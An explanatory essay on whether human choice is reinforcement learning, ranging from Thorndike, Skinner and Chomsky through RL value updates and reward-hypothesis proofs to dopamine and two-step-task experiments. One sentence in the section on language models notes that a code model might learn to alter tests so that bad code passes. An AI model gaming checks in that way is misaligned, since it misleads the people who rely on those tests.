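# Are humans more than reinforcement learners? Agency, autonomy and who must take the final decision

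## The claim, its history and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns from reward which actions to take. Engineers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots and write text, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals and people choose. This shared theory has revived an old dispute about whether human choice is anything more than learning from reward, and whether people have good reasons to keep certain decisions for themselves.

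Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A doctor reads his ECG and a blood test for heart damage, listens to his account, and either admits him or sends him home. Admission uses up a bed and exposes him to tests he may not need, but he may have a heart attack after being sent home. An imaginary trained system, built from standard components, receives the same record. Its designers chose a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome: high if the patient is well after thirty days, low if he has had a heart attack, with a small deduction for each night in hospital. From many earlier cases the system has learned a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. For this patient the policy gives "discharge", and the doctor makes the same decision.

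She seems to differ from the system in several ways. She can tell the patient why he may go home. She may have noticed that the ward was full and refused to let that influence her decision. If he dies, his family will want to hear from her. A sceptic would reply that her scruples and candour are also habits built by reward, since teachers praised her for clear explanations and colleagues frowned on careless discharges. Listing more differences will not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about what explaining her behaviour by past reward would take away from her.

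### Three questions

People often treat three separate questions as one. The first, whether human choice works by reinforcement learning, is an empirical question for experiments on behaviour and the brain. The second, whether a chooser of that kind can be autonomous, is conceptual, because experiments help little until someone says what autonomy requires. The third, whether people must keep the final decision, is normative, because it concerns what hospitals and other institutions ought to do. The final decision is the last step at which someone can approve, change or refuse an action before it takes effect.

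Even if neuroscientists proved that the doctor's choice came from a reward-learning process in her brain, it would not follow that she lacks autonomy. That conclusion also requires the premise that people cannot examine dispositions they acquired through reward and make them their own, which a brain scan cannot establish. Nor would the proof justify letting the hospital's system discharge patients on its own. The system's reward function might give too much weight to nights in hospital, and two reward learners with different training make different mistakes, so the doctor could still catch errors that the system misses.

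The independence holds in the other direction too. Suppose human choice turned out to involve something no reinforcement learner could have. There would still be a serious case for letting the system decide if it missed fewer heart attacks than the doctors did. Anyone who opposed that would need a moral argument about what hospitals owe their patients, because a fact about how doctors' brains work would not be enough.

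### From the law of effect to reinforcement learning

Critics object that reward-based accounts treat a person as a stimulus processor, meaning that present input and past reward fully explain the person's behaviour, and reasons and self-chosen ends play no role. This picture comes from behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour through observable events, and from earlier work on animal learning.

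Its central idea is older than the school's best-known members. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called it the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, a response closely followed by satisfaction becomes more strongly connected with the situation, and so more likely next time. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort changes it more. Thorndike thought this law and a second, that repetition also strengthens connections, explained all learning. A child learns to talk because parents reward whichever bit of babble sounds most like a word. A student learns to recognise triangles because the response "triangle" goes with many figures that share three sides and little else. Thorndike extended the claim to intellect and morality. On his account, the doctor's thought "this one should stay in" moves her to act only because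 training has tied that thought to that act. He conceded that proving that a bare idea never produces an act was "a practical impossibility" in human beings, because their ideas and habits are so intertwined.

According to Leahey, in *Thorndike, Edward*, B. F. Skinner's principles of reinforcement grew out of the law of effect, although Skinner did not think of learning as forming connections. In his standard experiment, a rat in a box presses a bar, a food pellet drops, and the rat presses more often. If the pellet drops only when a light flashes, the rat learns to press only when it flashes. An experimenter can quickly shape quite elaborate behaviour by rewarding successive approximations to it. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner applied the terms stimulus, response and reinforcement to human speech.

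Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, described the resulting thesis as the claim that present stimulation and the history of reinforcement are overwhelmingly important, while the speaker's own contribution is trivial. This is essentially the stimulus processor, though without that name. Chomsky's main argument against the thesis is that it fails whether its terms are read strictly or loosely. If "stimulus" and "reinforcement" keep the strict sense they have in bar-pressing experiments, the theory covers almost none of human speech. If they are stretched to cover speech, they become new labels for ordinary mental vocabulary. For example, Skinner held that when someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the viewer might have said that it hung too low, clashed with the wallpaper or brought back a camping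 trip, and each time the theorist would name a different property as the stimulus. The theorist can identify the stimulus only after hearing the response, and so cannot use it to predict what the viewer will say.

The term "reinforcement" has worse problems. Skinner held that a writer can be reinforced by readers centuries later, and a speaker by circumstances the speaker only describes. If the reward doesn't have to reach the person, or even exist, then "X is reinforced by Y" means only that X wants or likes Y. The laboratory version had a related weakness, because Skinner defined a reinforcer as something that strengthens a response. That is a sensible way to identify reinforcers, but it makes the law that reinforcers strengthen responses true by definition.

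Chomsky also cited an experiment by Blodgett in which rats explored a maze without any reward. Once food appeared, their errors dropped markedly compared with those of rats that had not explored, so they had learned the layout without being rewarded. He also noted that monkeys learned to tell objects apart when their only reward was thirty seconds of looking out of a window, and that adults understand newspaper sentences unlike any they have met before. To explain language, Chomsky proposed that each speaker has an internal grammar, a system of rules that generates sentences, and that children construct it with abilities that may be largely inborn.

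Chomsky argued that anyone who wants to predict the behavior of a complex organism "(or machine)" should expect to need knowledge of its internal structure. He accepted that reinforcement plays a significant part, and he did not object to working out how responses depend on the history of inputs. His argument does not defend free choice against mechanism. A machine with enough internal structure falls outside Skinner's description for the same reason that a child does.

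The proposal about grammar has held up less well than the criticism. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that large language models begin training without built-in rules of grammar, yet produce fluent text in reply to an open-ended range of prompts, which rule-based programs never did to the same degree. They add that this training differs fundamentally from the way people acquire language, so the models' success leaves open how children do it. The models also give little support to Skinner's account, since they first acquire language by predicting text, without being rewarded for speaking.

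Reinforcement learning kept the core idea of the law of effect, which is that a learner tries actions and reward makes the successful ones more frequent. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn this way, with a "pain" stimulus that cancelled its tentative choices and a "pleasure" stimulus that made them permanent. Much of what the field added came from the engineering theory of control that Richard Bellman and others developed in the 1950s, and it deals with the problem of delayed reward, which Thorndike had already noticed. He imagined four boxes in which turning a button frees a cat after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds, and wrote that the cat would learn the one-second box fastest and almost certainly never learn the slowest.

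The outcomes of the chest-pain patients are known only after thirty days. An RL system can learn despite such a delay because it stores values. A value here is the total future reward that the system predicts for a situation or an action, and the term has no moral meaning. When an alarming blood result comes in, the prediction drops at once, and the system can learn from that drop long before the thirty days are over. Some RL systems also plan, using a model of the world to work out where each action would lead before choosing one. Such a system could do what Blodgett's rats did and learn a maze before there is any food in it.

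Once the learner has predictions and plans of its own, Chomsky's charge that behaviourists ignored the organism's contribution no longer applies. A person could be a reinforcement learner without fitting Skinner's description. Chomsky's charge about reinforcement is harder to answer. RL researchers work with a reward hypothesis, which holds that all of an artificial agent's actions serve to maximise reward, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* raises the question of whether maximising reward can adequately explain human goals as well. The chest-pain system's reward function is written in its code, so one can check whether its choices maximise it. The doctor has no such code to inspect. If a researcher infers her reward function from whatever she pursues, the claim that she maximises reward cannot fail, and it amounts to saying that she does what she wants.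 The claim therefore has content only where someone can identify the reward independently of the choice it explains.

### Agents, autonomy and responsibility

In very general terms, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, but philosophers have usually meant something more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard conception on which agency consists in acting intentionally, which is closely tied to acting for a reason. An agent can still do something unintentionally by doing something else on purpose. If you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is something you did, because you meant to turn on the light.

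Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that this starting point makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler agents. Chai and Railton avoid the problem by treating agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and finds a place on a reef scores low but counts as an agent, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. A grain of sand in a current does not, even if it follows the same path as the larva. The larva and the vacuum cleaner have minimal agency, which is the pursuit of a goal by acting on the world and adjusting to the results. The chest-pain system also has minimal agency if it keeps learning from its cases, but this doesn't settle whether it ever acts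 for a reason.

"Autonomy" is more confusing because engineers and philosophers use the word differently. In the engineers' sense, here called operational autonomy, a vehicle or weapon is autonomous if it functions properly without direct human intervention (Spiegel 2024, *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*). Philosophers mean self-government, which is acting on ends and rules that one has examined and made one's own, though theories differ on what the examining involves.

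Spiegel cites the philosophers Julian Nida-Rümelin and Markus Gabriel among the critics of the engineers' usage, which they say blurs the line between the autonomous and the automatic. Both words begin with the Greek for "self". The second part of "autonomy" comes from *nomos*, law, while Spiegel links the second part of "automaton" to movement. An autonomous being sets the rules for its own actions, and an automaton carries out movements that someone else has programmed. By that test the chest-pain system is an automaton, no matter how rarely a human steps in.

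Spiegel argues that learning algorithms work quite independently of their programmers and users, and are more autonomous than a coffee machine. She concludes that the boundary seems to be fluid rather than absolute.

The inference does not hold as it stands. A learning system differs from a coffee machine in its operational autonomy, and the critics can grant any amount of that. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and came up with entirely novel moves. Chai and Railton report that its developers argued it played better as they removed human input, but AlphaZero did not choose winning as its goal.

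Still, Spiegel has a point, because the critics' definition of an automaton does not fit AlphaZero either. Nobody programmed its moves, just as nobody programmed the discharge of this particular patient. Such a system follows rules it learned through its own trials, but its designers decided what counts as success, and neither of the two old terms describes that combination well. Chai and Railton observe that AI systems still get their goals mostly from the people who operate them, whereas humans and other natural agents form and modify their end goals as well as their plans. Much of the dispute over machine autonomy is about whether that difference is enough to justify the whole distinction.

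The dispute matters because many traditions, as Spiegel notes, treat autonomy as a mark of responsible persons, who determine their own actions and so have to justify them. Responsibility can be causal, moral or legal. Suppose the patient goes home and dies that night. The doctor's decision helped cause his death, as a storm helps cause a shipwreck, but causal responsibility doesn't imply fault. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame; Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, adds punishment to the list. The doctor doesn't deserve blame if the laboratory swapped two blood samples and she had no way of knowing, but she does if she skipped the test to leave on time. Legal liability concerns what a court can impose, such as damages, and it can fall on a hospital even if no single employee did anything blameworthy.

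If the system were in her place, its output would be among the causes of the death, and a court could make the hospital or the manufacturer pay. Blame is harder to assign. Spiegel finds no evidence that any current AI is autonomous in the sense that would make it responsible, and thinks it is hard to predict whether one will be. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, she suggests that people could meanwhile regard artificial agents much as they regard infants and the more complex animals, as beings that have purposes but that nobody holds responsible.

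## How a reinforcement learner makes a choice

A reinforcement learner works in a loop. It receives a description of its situation, called a state, and picks an action. The action brings a reward, a single number, and leads to a new state. The learner uses both to correct its stored values, which then guide its next choice. For the chest-pain system, a state might be "normal ECG, first blood test normal, second test pending", and the possible actions might be to wait, admit or discharge.

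Reward and value are easy to confuse. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, distinguishes them with the example of making coffee. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't rewarding, but it has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which is. Similarly, the chest-pain system gets no reward for ordering a second blood test, but ordering one may still be the most valuable thing it can do.

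### Values and how they change

The learner tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and if γ is 1, delay makes no difference. The value of a state is the average return that follows it under the learner's policy.

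The learner doesn't know these values at the start and has to estimate them. A standard rule, temporal-difference learning, corrects the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of the value of state s, which the learner has just left, r is the reward it received on leaving, and V(s′) is its estimate for the new state s′. The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old estimate. The sum r + γV(s′) is a new estimate of the value of s that includes the latest step. Subtracting the old estimate from it gives the prediction error, shown in square brackets. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the learner corrects in each update.

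Suppose the patient is waiting for his second blood test, and the system values this state at 0.80. The result is alarming and moves him to a state valued at 0.50, with no reward yet. If γ is 1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30, and with α at 0.2 the system lowers its estimate for the waiting state to 0.74. Haas recounts that neuroscientists took up this rule because it closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons.

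To choose, the system needs a value for each action in a state, and the same rule can supply it. Take the simplest case, with one decision followed by one outcome. The reward is 1 if the patient is well after thirty days and 0 if he has fallen ill, and a hospital bed costs 0.20. (These figures keep the arithmetic easy and are not medical estimates.) For patients with this record, the system values discharge at 0.60 and admission at 0.50, so it discharges the patient. He falls ill. The reward is 0, and no further state follows, so the update is:

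0.60 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.60) = 0.48

Admission, at 0.50, now has the higher value, and the system will admit the next patient with the same record.

A single bad outcome has reversed the policy. With α at 0.05, the value of discharge would have fallen only to 0.57 and the choice would have stayed the same. A high learning rate lets a system respond quickly when the world changes, but also makes it overreact to bad luck. The system also gets no new evidence about discharge once it admits everyone with this record, so its estimate will stay at 0.48 even if the true figure is 0.60. The usual remedy is exploration, which means occasionally trying an action with a lower estimated value. In a board game this only loses a few games, but in an emergency department it would mean sending some patients home when the system estimates that admitting them is better, so designers have a strong reason to do the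 exploring in a simulation.

### Stored values and planning

The system described so far is model-free. It compares the values stored in its table, which doesn't record why admission is worth 0.50. A model-based system calculates that value when it needs it. Its model gives an admitted patient a 0.70 probability of staying well, and using a bed reduces the reward by 0.20, so admission is worth 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. As long as nothing changes, the two systems make the same choice.

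Then the hospital announces an infection on the ward, which cuts the probability that an admitted patient stays well from 0.70 to 0.60. The model-based system recalculates the value of admission as 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40. The value of discharge is still 0.48, so it sends the next patient home. The model-free system keeps admitting patients because its table still contains 0.50, and only the outcomes of those patients can change that number. If the first one falls ill, the reward is −0.20, the value of admission drops to 0.36, and the system switches to discharge. If he stays well, the reward is 0.80 and the value rises to 0.56, although admission has become more dangerous.

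Planning also has drawbacks. The model may be wrong, and a decision with many steps can have too many possible futures to work through. Many systems therefore combine planning with learned values. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, searches some moves ahead and uses learned values to evaluate the positions where its search stops.

The name "stimulus processor" fits the model-free system, because its choice depends on the patient's record and a table that sums up past rewards. If the designers added ward infections to the state, the system might learn to send patients home during an outbreak, but only after going through outbreaks. The name fits the model-based system much less well. Explaining why it sent the patient home requires mentioning the infection and what the model implied about admitted patients, even though no past reward had anything to do with infections. In a modest sense,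 the infection was its reason for changing course. The other half of the charge still applies, because the designers decided what a healthy patient and a bed are worth, and planning only serves those ends.

### Which goals a reward can express

If a planner's goals come from its reward function, it matters which goals a reward function can express. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives at each step.

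In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton, suggested more boldly that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the location. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, whose reward was 0 until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Researchers had earlier treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems, each with its own objective, but AlphaZero learned all of them by maximising this single reward.

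One early reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), accepts that a single reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but argues that other abilities involve several objectives at once. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, as the chest-pain reward does with health and beds. The dispute is therefore about goals that are not weighted sums, and mathematicians can study those goals directly.

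*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward function. Markov rewards, the standard kind, depend only on the current step. In one example, an agent on a grid must keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies (always up, down, left or right) better than all the others.

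Another of their examples can be applied to the hospital. Suppose identical patients arrive by day and by night, and the hospital wants the system to be fair by treating them alike. The system may admit both or discharge both, but not admit one and discharge the other. A Markov reward assigns a number to each of four events: day admission, day discharge, night admission and night discharge. The two acceptable policies together use each number once, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total, so no Markov reward can put both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones.

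Abel and colleagues also checked how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward could single out each set. In nearly all the settings, some sets failed the test, and failure became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Toy environments can't show how often a Markov reward fails to capture a real goal, but the problem isn't limited to contrived cases. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

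Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a Markov reward captures the preferences if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

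- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in its place.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a fixed discount for that event.

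These conditions commit a designer to moral judgements. By setting the penalty for using a bed at 0.20, the chest-pain designers have made a patient who certainly stays well in hospital (0.80) exactly as good as a gamble that gives him four chances in five of staying well at home and one in five of falling ill. Continuity requires that there be some odds at which the two are equally good. A hospital that puts health strictly first, and considers beds only to break ties, rejects every such gamble. No bed penalty represents that hospital's goal exactly, although a very low one may come close enough in practice.

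Completeness is also open to doubt. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point to the philosophical view that some values, such as happiness and justice, cannot be compared. Being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them, but a reward function has to give both a number. They also note that independence rules out some attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a guaranteed prize to a larger but slightly uncertain one, then reverse that preference when both prizes become unlikely. Someone who shows this pattern, made famous by the economist Maurice Allais, cannot be maximising the expected value of any fixed score for the prizes. If we call such people irrational, the hypothesis describes the goals people ought to have and no longer covers everything we mean by goals.

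Some of these results can be avoided if the reward may depend on the whole history. The system can then receive a bonus at night for repeating what it did by day, which removes the fairness problem. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough with rewards of this kind. The reward for each event is the amount by which it improves the history so far. In general, though, computing such a reward requires remembering everything that has happened, which a limited agent may be unable to do.

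### Whether people maximise reward

This freedom to choose the reward is a problem for the claim that people are reward maximisers. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to make any fixed policy optimal by setting the reward to +1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The doctor would then get +1 for each thing she does and −1 for anything else she might have done, so she would maximise her reward perfectly. A colleague who made the opposite decision about every patient would also do so, under a reward built the same way from his own decisions. The claim fits both of them equally well, so it doesn't explain why either of them decided as they did.

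Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a suitably chosen reward can induce any behaviour, but say that their hypothesis is much stronger because it concerns abilities that arise as by-products of pursuing a simpler goal. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, since its main support is that observed solutions are consistent with it. That criticism is too harsh on the AlphaZero example, where the developers fixed the reward before anyone saw the play, but it is fair for the squirrel example. Silver and colleagues suggest that a squirrel maximising survival time or reproductive success would develop much the same abilities as one minimising hunger. If so, engineers need not worry much about picking the right reward, but nobody can tell from the squirrel's abilities which reward it maximises, or whether it maximises one at all.

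The claim that people are reinforcement learners therefore faces a dilemma like the one Chomsky posed for Skinner's "stimulus". If reward means something narrow, such as a Markov reward for food, money or praise, the claim has content but is probably false of someone who cares about treating like cases alike. If reward can be any function of a person's whole history, the claim fits nearly any behaviour, so it predicts nothing.

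A claim about mechanism avoids the dilemma. Haas contrasts such claims with neoclassical economics, in which people choose as if they were maximising an internal quantity, and it doesn't matter whether the quantity exists. Neuroeconomists make the riskier claim that the brain actually assigns values to the options and compares them on a common scale. They infer how much a person values each option from one set of choices, then look for brain signals that match. The claim could fail because there is no such signal, because the signal doesn't change as the prediction error implies, or because altering it doesn't change later choices.

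Behaviour can also be evidence against particular learning mechanisms. Suppose the doctor discharges a patient who then falls ill, and she learns that the laboratory had swapped his blood sample with someone else's. A simple model-free learner would still lower the value of discharge from 0.60 to 0.48, because the reward was 0. If the doctor learns that way, she should become more cautious with the next patient who has the same record, but if she uses a model of how the illness and the tests are connected, she should blame the laboratory and carry on as before. Neither prediction depends on a reward function invented after watching her.

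Even a successful test would leave open where the rewards come from. Haas explains that the taste of an apple reaches the brain as a sensation, which the brain itself has to treat as rewarding. One proposal is that evolution supplied mechanisms for doing this with things like food and water. Another adds that people set goals for themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that the brain computes reward from how close they are to reaching them. Haas leaves the question open. If the second proposal is right, some of a person's rewards exist because of her goals, so those rewards cannot fully explain why she has the goals.

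### Language models and the reward that trained them

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to change how it answers. They treat writing as a series of choices. The state is the user's request and the text produced so far. An action is choosing the next word or piece of a word. The policy is the network, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The reward usually comes once, when the answer is complete.

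Some of these rewards come from people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is then used as the reward. In 2025 and 2026 developers have also relied heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematical problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Some of these tasks are long, and the model may search for information, run programs and correct its mistakes before it receives a score.

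Many of the methods adjust the policy directly instead of keeping a table of values. In one common version, the model writes several answers to the same problem. If two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.5. The training program then changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. The average acts as the predicted reward, and the difference between each answer's reward and the average works like a prediction error.

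The reward function stays outside the network in this procedure. During training, the reward model or test program runs separately, and its scores determine how the weights change. The developers then usually freeze the weights and release the model. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan criticise their field's habit of treating learning as a search that stops once the agent has found a solution, and a frozen model is a clear example of learning that has stopped. The network can answer a user's question without receiving a reward afterwards, and its answer would be the same if the developers had already deleted the reward model.

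Systems differ in whether they contain their reward function and choose by it. The model-based chest-pain system does, because it uses the worth of a healthy patient and the price of a bed in every decision. A language model may also have learned to represent something like its reward, because a network can score well by predicting what the scoring program will check and aiming at that. For example, a model trained to write code might learn to alter the tests so that bad code passes. But high reward in training doesn't show that a model represents its reward, since other policies could have earned the same reward.

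Suppose that at the hospital where the chest-pain system trained, the patients in real danger were exactly those who came by ambulance. One policy admits patients with alarming blood results, and another admits patients who came by ambulance. Both earn the same reward in training. At a rural hospital where relatives drive patients in, the ambulance policy sends home people who are having heart attacks. This policy pursues neither the patients' health nor the reward that measured it, even though no other reward shaped the policy. To find out which policy a trained system has learned, someone has to test it on cases where the two policies would make different decisions or examine how the network reaches its decisions.

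## What experiments show about human reward learning

Like engineers studying a trained system, psychologists cannot look up the rule a person learns by, so they design tasks in which different rules favour different choices, and record what people do. Neuroscientists also check whether brain activity follows the quantities that a rule would compute. Much of the credibility of the idea that people are reinforcement learners came from brain recordings, while many of the recent doubts come from studies of behaviour.

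### Dopamine and the prediction error

Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine across large parts of the brain. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys receiving drops of fruit juice. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the firing closely matches the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* describes the pattern. When a reward arrived unexpectedly, the neurons fired a short burst. Once the animal had learned that a signal reliably came before the reward, the neurons stopped responding to the reward. When the animal expected a reward and none came, their firing dropped below its normal rate.

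The temporal-difference rule produces the same three results. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1. Before learning, the animal predicts nothing, so the juice brings an error of 1 − 0 = 1. After learning, it predicts the juice fully, so the error is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The rule also implies that the burst moves to the signal, because the signal arrives without warning and raises the prediction from 0 to 1. The recordings show this too. If the neurons only registered how pleasant the juice was, they would have kept responding to it after the animal learned to expect it.

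According to *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, a 2010 review, the size of dopamine neurons' response varies with the difference between the actual and predicted reward. If a reward comes late, the neurons fire less at the time it was due and more when it arrives, so their response depends on the reward's timing as well as its amount. Negative errors, when the reward is less than predicted, are harder to measure from a neuron's firing rate because the rate cannot fall below zero.

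The match is also clearer for groups of neurons than for single ones. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* (2024) reports recordings from 44 dopamine neurons in healthy rats. The group's firing shifted in the predicted directions, but in individual tests only 13 neurons responded significantly to unexpected reward, and only 7 fired significantly less when an expected reward failed to come. The main finding is that these changes depend on the hippocampus, a region important for memory. This suggests that the predictions draw on more than a running tally of rewards.

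The discovery encouraged researchers to look for reward learning well beyond choices about food. In *The Evaluative Mind*, Haas (2023) lists work on vision, attention, memory and self-control. For example, reward predicts what people attend to more precisely than an object's location or how much it stands out does. She credits the theory with predicting how the reward system works, whereas rival theories of the mind have often explained results already known.

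Researchers broadly accept the original recordings but disagree about what the dopamine signal is for. Schultz first thought it transferred the value of a reward back to whatever predicts it. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed instead that when something important happens, the animal works backward to learn what tends to come before it, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. In 2023 Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman argued from experiments on mice that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns from its actions. In the update rule, dopamine would then change the learning rate α, whereas in the standard interpretation it carries the error that α multiplies.

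*Dopamine's role in learning may be broader than previously thought* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of 100 people that further complicates the standard reading. The study suggests that dopamine affects both fast, effortful thinking and slower, habit-forming learning. A drug that alters learning by changing dopamine levels may therefore be acting on working memory, the small store of information a person can hold in mind at once.

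All of these rival theories still give reward a role in learning. If Coddington and his colleagues are right, mice are still reinforcement learners, but they adjust a policy directly. The recordings are good evidence that mammalian brains compute something close to a prediction error. They are much weaker evidence of how people use that signal in complicated decisions, because a signal can be present in the brain without determining the choice.

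### Habits, goals and the two-step task

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an animal acts from habit or toward a goal. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets less desirable to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by giving it a drug that makes it ill after eating them. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers anything, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing brings food it doesn't want. If it presses less than before, it must be using its knowledge both that pressing produces those pellets and that it no longer wants them. Psychologists call this goal-directed action. If it keeps pressing at the old rate, they call the pressing a habit. Rats' pressing is typically goal-directed after moderate training, but often habitual after long training.

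In RL terms, the goal-directed rat behaves like a model-based learner, and the other like a model-free learner with an out-of-date value for the lever. But the second rat may store no value at all and simply tend to repeat what it has often done. Devaluation experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations, and the difference matters in the dispute about human learning.

Researchers have found it hard to produce habits of this kind in human volunteers. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create them through longer training. That may mean people rely on goals more than rats do, or that a few laboratory sessions are a poor substitute for years of practice.

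Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a test, now known as the two-step task, that does not need a spoiled reward. On each trial a person chooses between two options labelled with Tibetan characters, which mean nothing to her. Each option has fixed odds of leading to one of two coloured screens 70% of the time and to the other 30%. On the second screen she chooses again between two options, each with its own chance of paying out money. Those four chances drift slowly, so she has to keep learning. Seventeen people did 201 trials each, with two seconds for every choice, while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains.

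Suppose choosing "left" leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and choosing "right" does the reverse. A participant chooses left, lands on blue, and wins. A model-free learner will now be more likely to choose left because that choice ended in a reward, whereas a model-based learner will be more likely to choose right because it leads to blue more often. If the model-based learner now thinks blue is worth 0.60 and pink 0.40, left is worth 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.46, and right is worth 0.54.

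People used both model-free and model-based learning. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a reward, as model-free learning predicts, but the effect of the reward also depended on whether the route had been common or rare, as model-based learning predicts. In the best-fitting model, a weighted mixture of the two, the median weight was 61% on model-free values and 39% on model-based ones. Individuals differed a good deal. Of the 17 people, 14 showed a clearly positive effect of reward, 10 showed a clear dependence on the route, and 7 showed both. People also tended to repeat their previous first choice whatever had happened, which neither kind of learning explains.

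The scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine, reflected both past rewards and which option usually led where. This was surprising because the region was thought to carry a purely model-free prediction error, which would reflect only past rewards. Planning influenced the signal more in people who planned more in their choices. Daw and his colleagues concluded that model-free learning and planning may not belong to separate systems. A prediction error in the brain therefore does not prove that the person is simply repeating what was rewarded before.

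Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare later questioned whether the behaviour was a mixture at all. They explain in their post *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that a person who plans with a wrong model of the task can easily look like a partly model-free learner. For example, someone who comes to believe that left now usually leads to blue will choose left again after winning at blue. She is planning, but the standard analysis would count her choice as model-free. They found that participants often misunderstand the task. In their 2020 paper, people given more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little if any simple model-free influence.

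This undermines the 61% figure as a measure of how much of human choice is habit, since at least part of it may reflect how well the experimenters explained the game. But a related experiment by Jan Gläscher and colleagues suggests that people who can plan do not always keep doing so. As *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) recounts, they first taught people where each choice led, and only afterwards told them what the final outcomes were worth. People chose sensibly straight away, much as Blodgett's rats ran a maze well once there was food in it, and only a model-based learner could have done so. Planning then quickly became less dominant.

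### Learning without values

Both sides of the argument about the two-step task assume that people learn values by some form of RL. Anne Collins, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, questions that assumption. In a talk abstract, she wrote that the success of RL models hides several separate processes underlying the behaviour.

Collins uses simple tasks in which people see a series of symbols and learn from feedback which button goes with each one. Brown University (2018) describes an early version that she ran with Michael Frank on 40 people to separate the brain signals of working memory from those of reinforcement learning. At that stage, they thought that working memory helped guide reinforcement learning.

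Collins's 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* uses seven datasets and proposes a model built from working memory and habit, without RL. According to the summary in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), the two processes run side by side. Working memory is fast and takes account of whether a response was right, but it holds little and forgets quickly. Habit is slow and strengthens the link between a symbol and a button every time the person presses that button, whether or not the press was correct.

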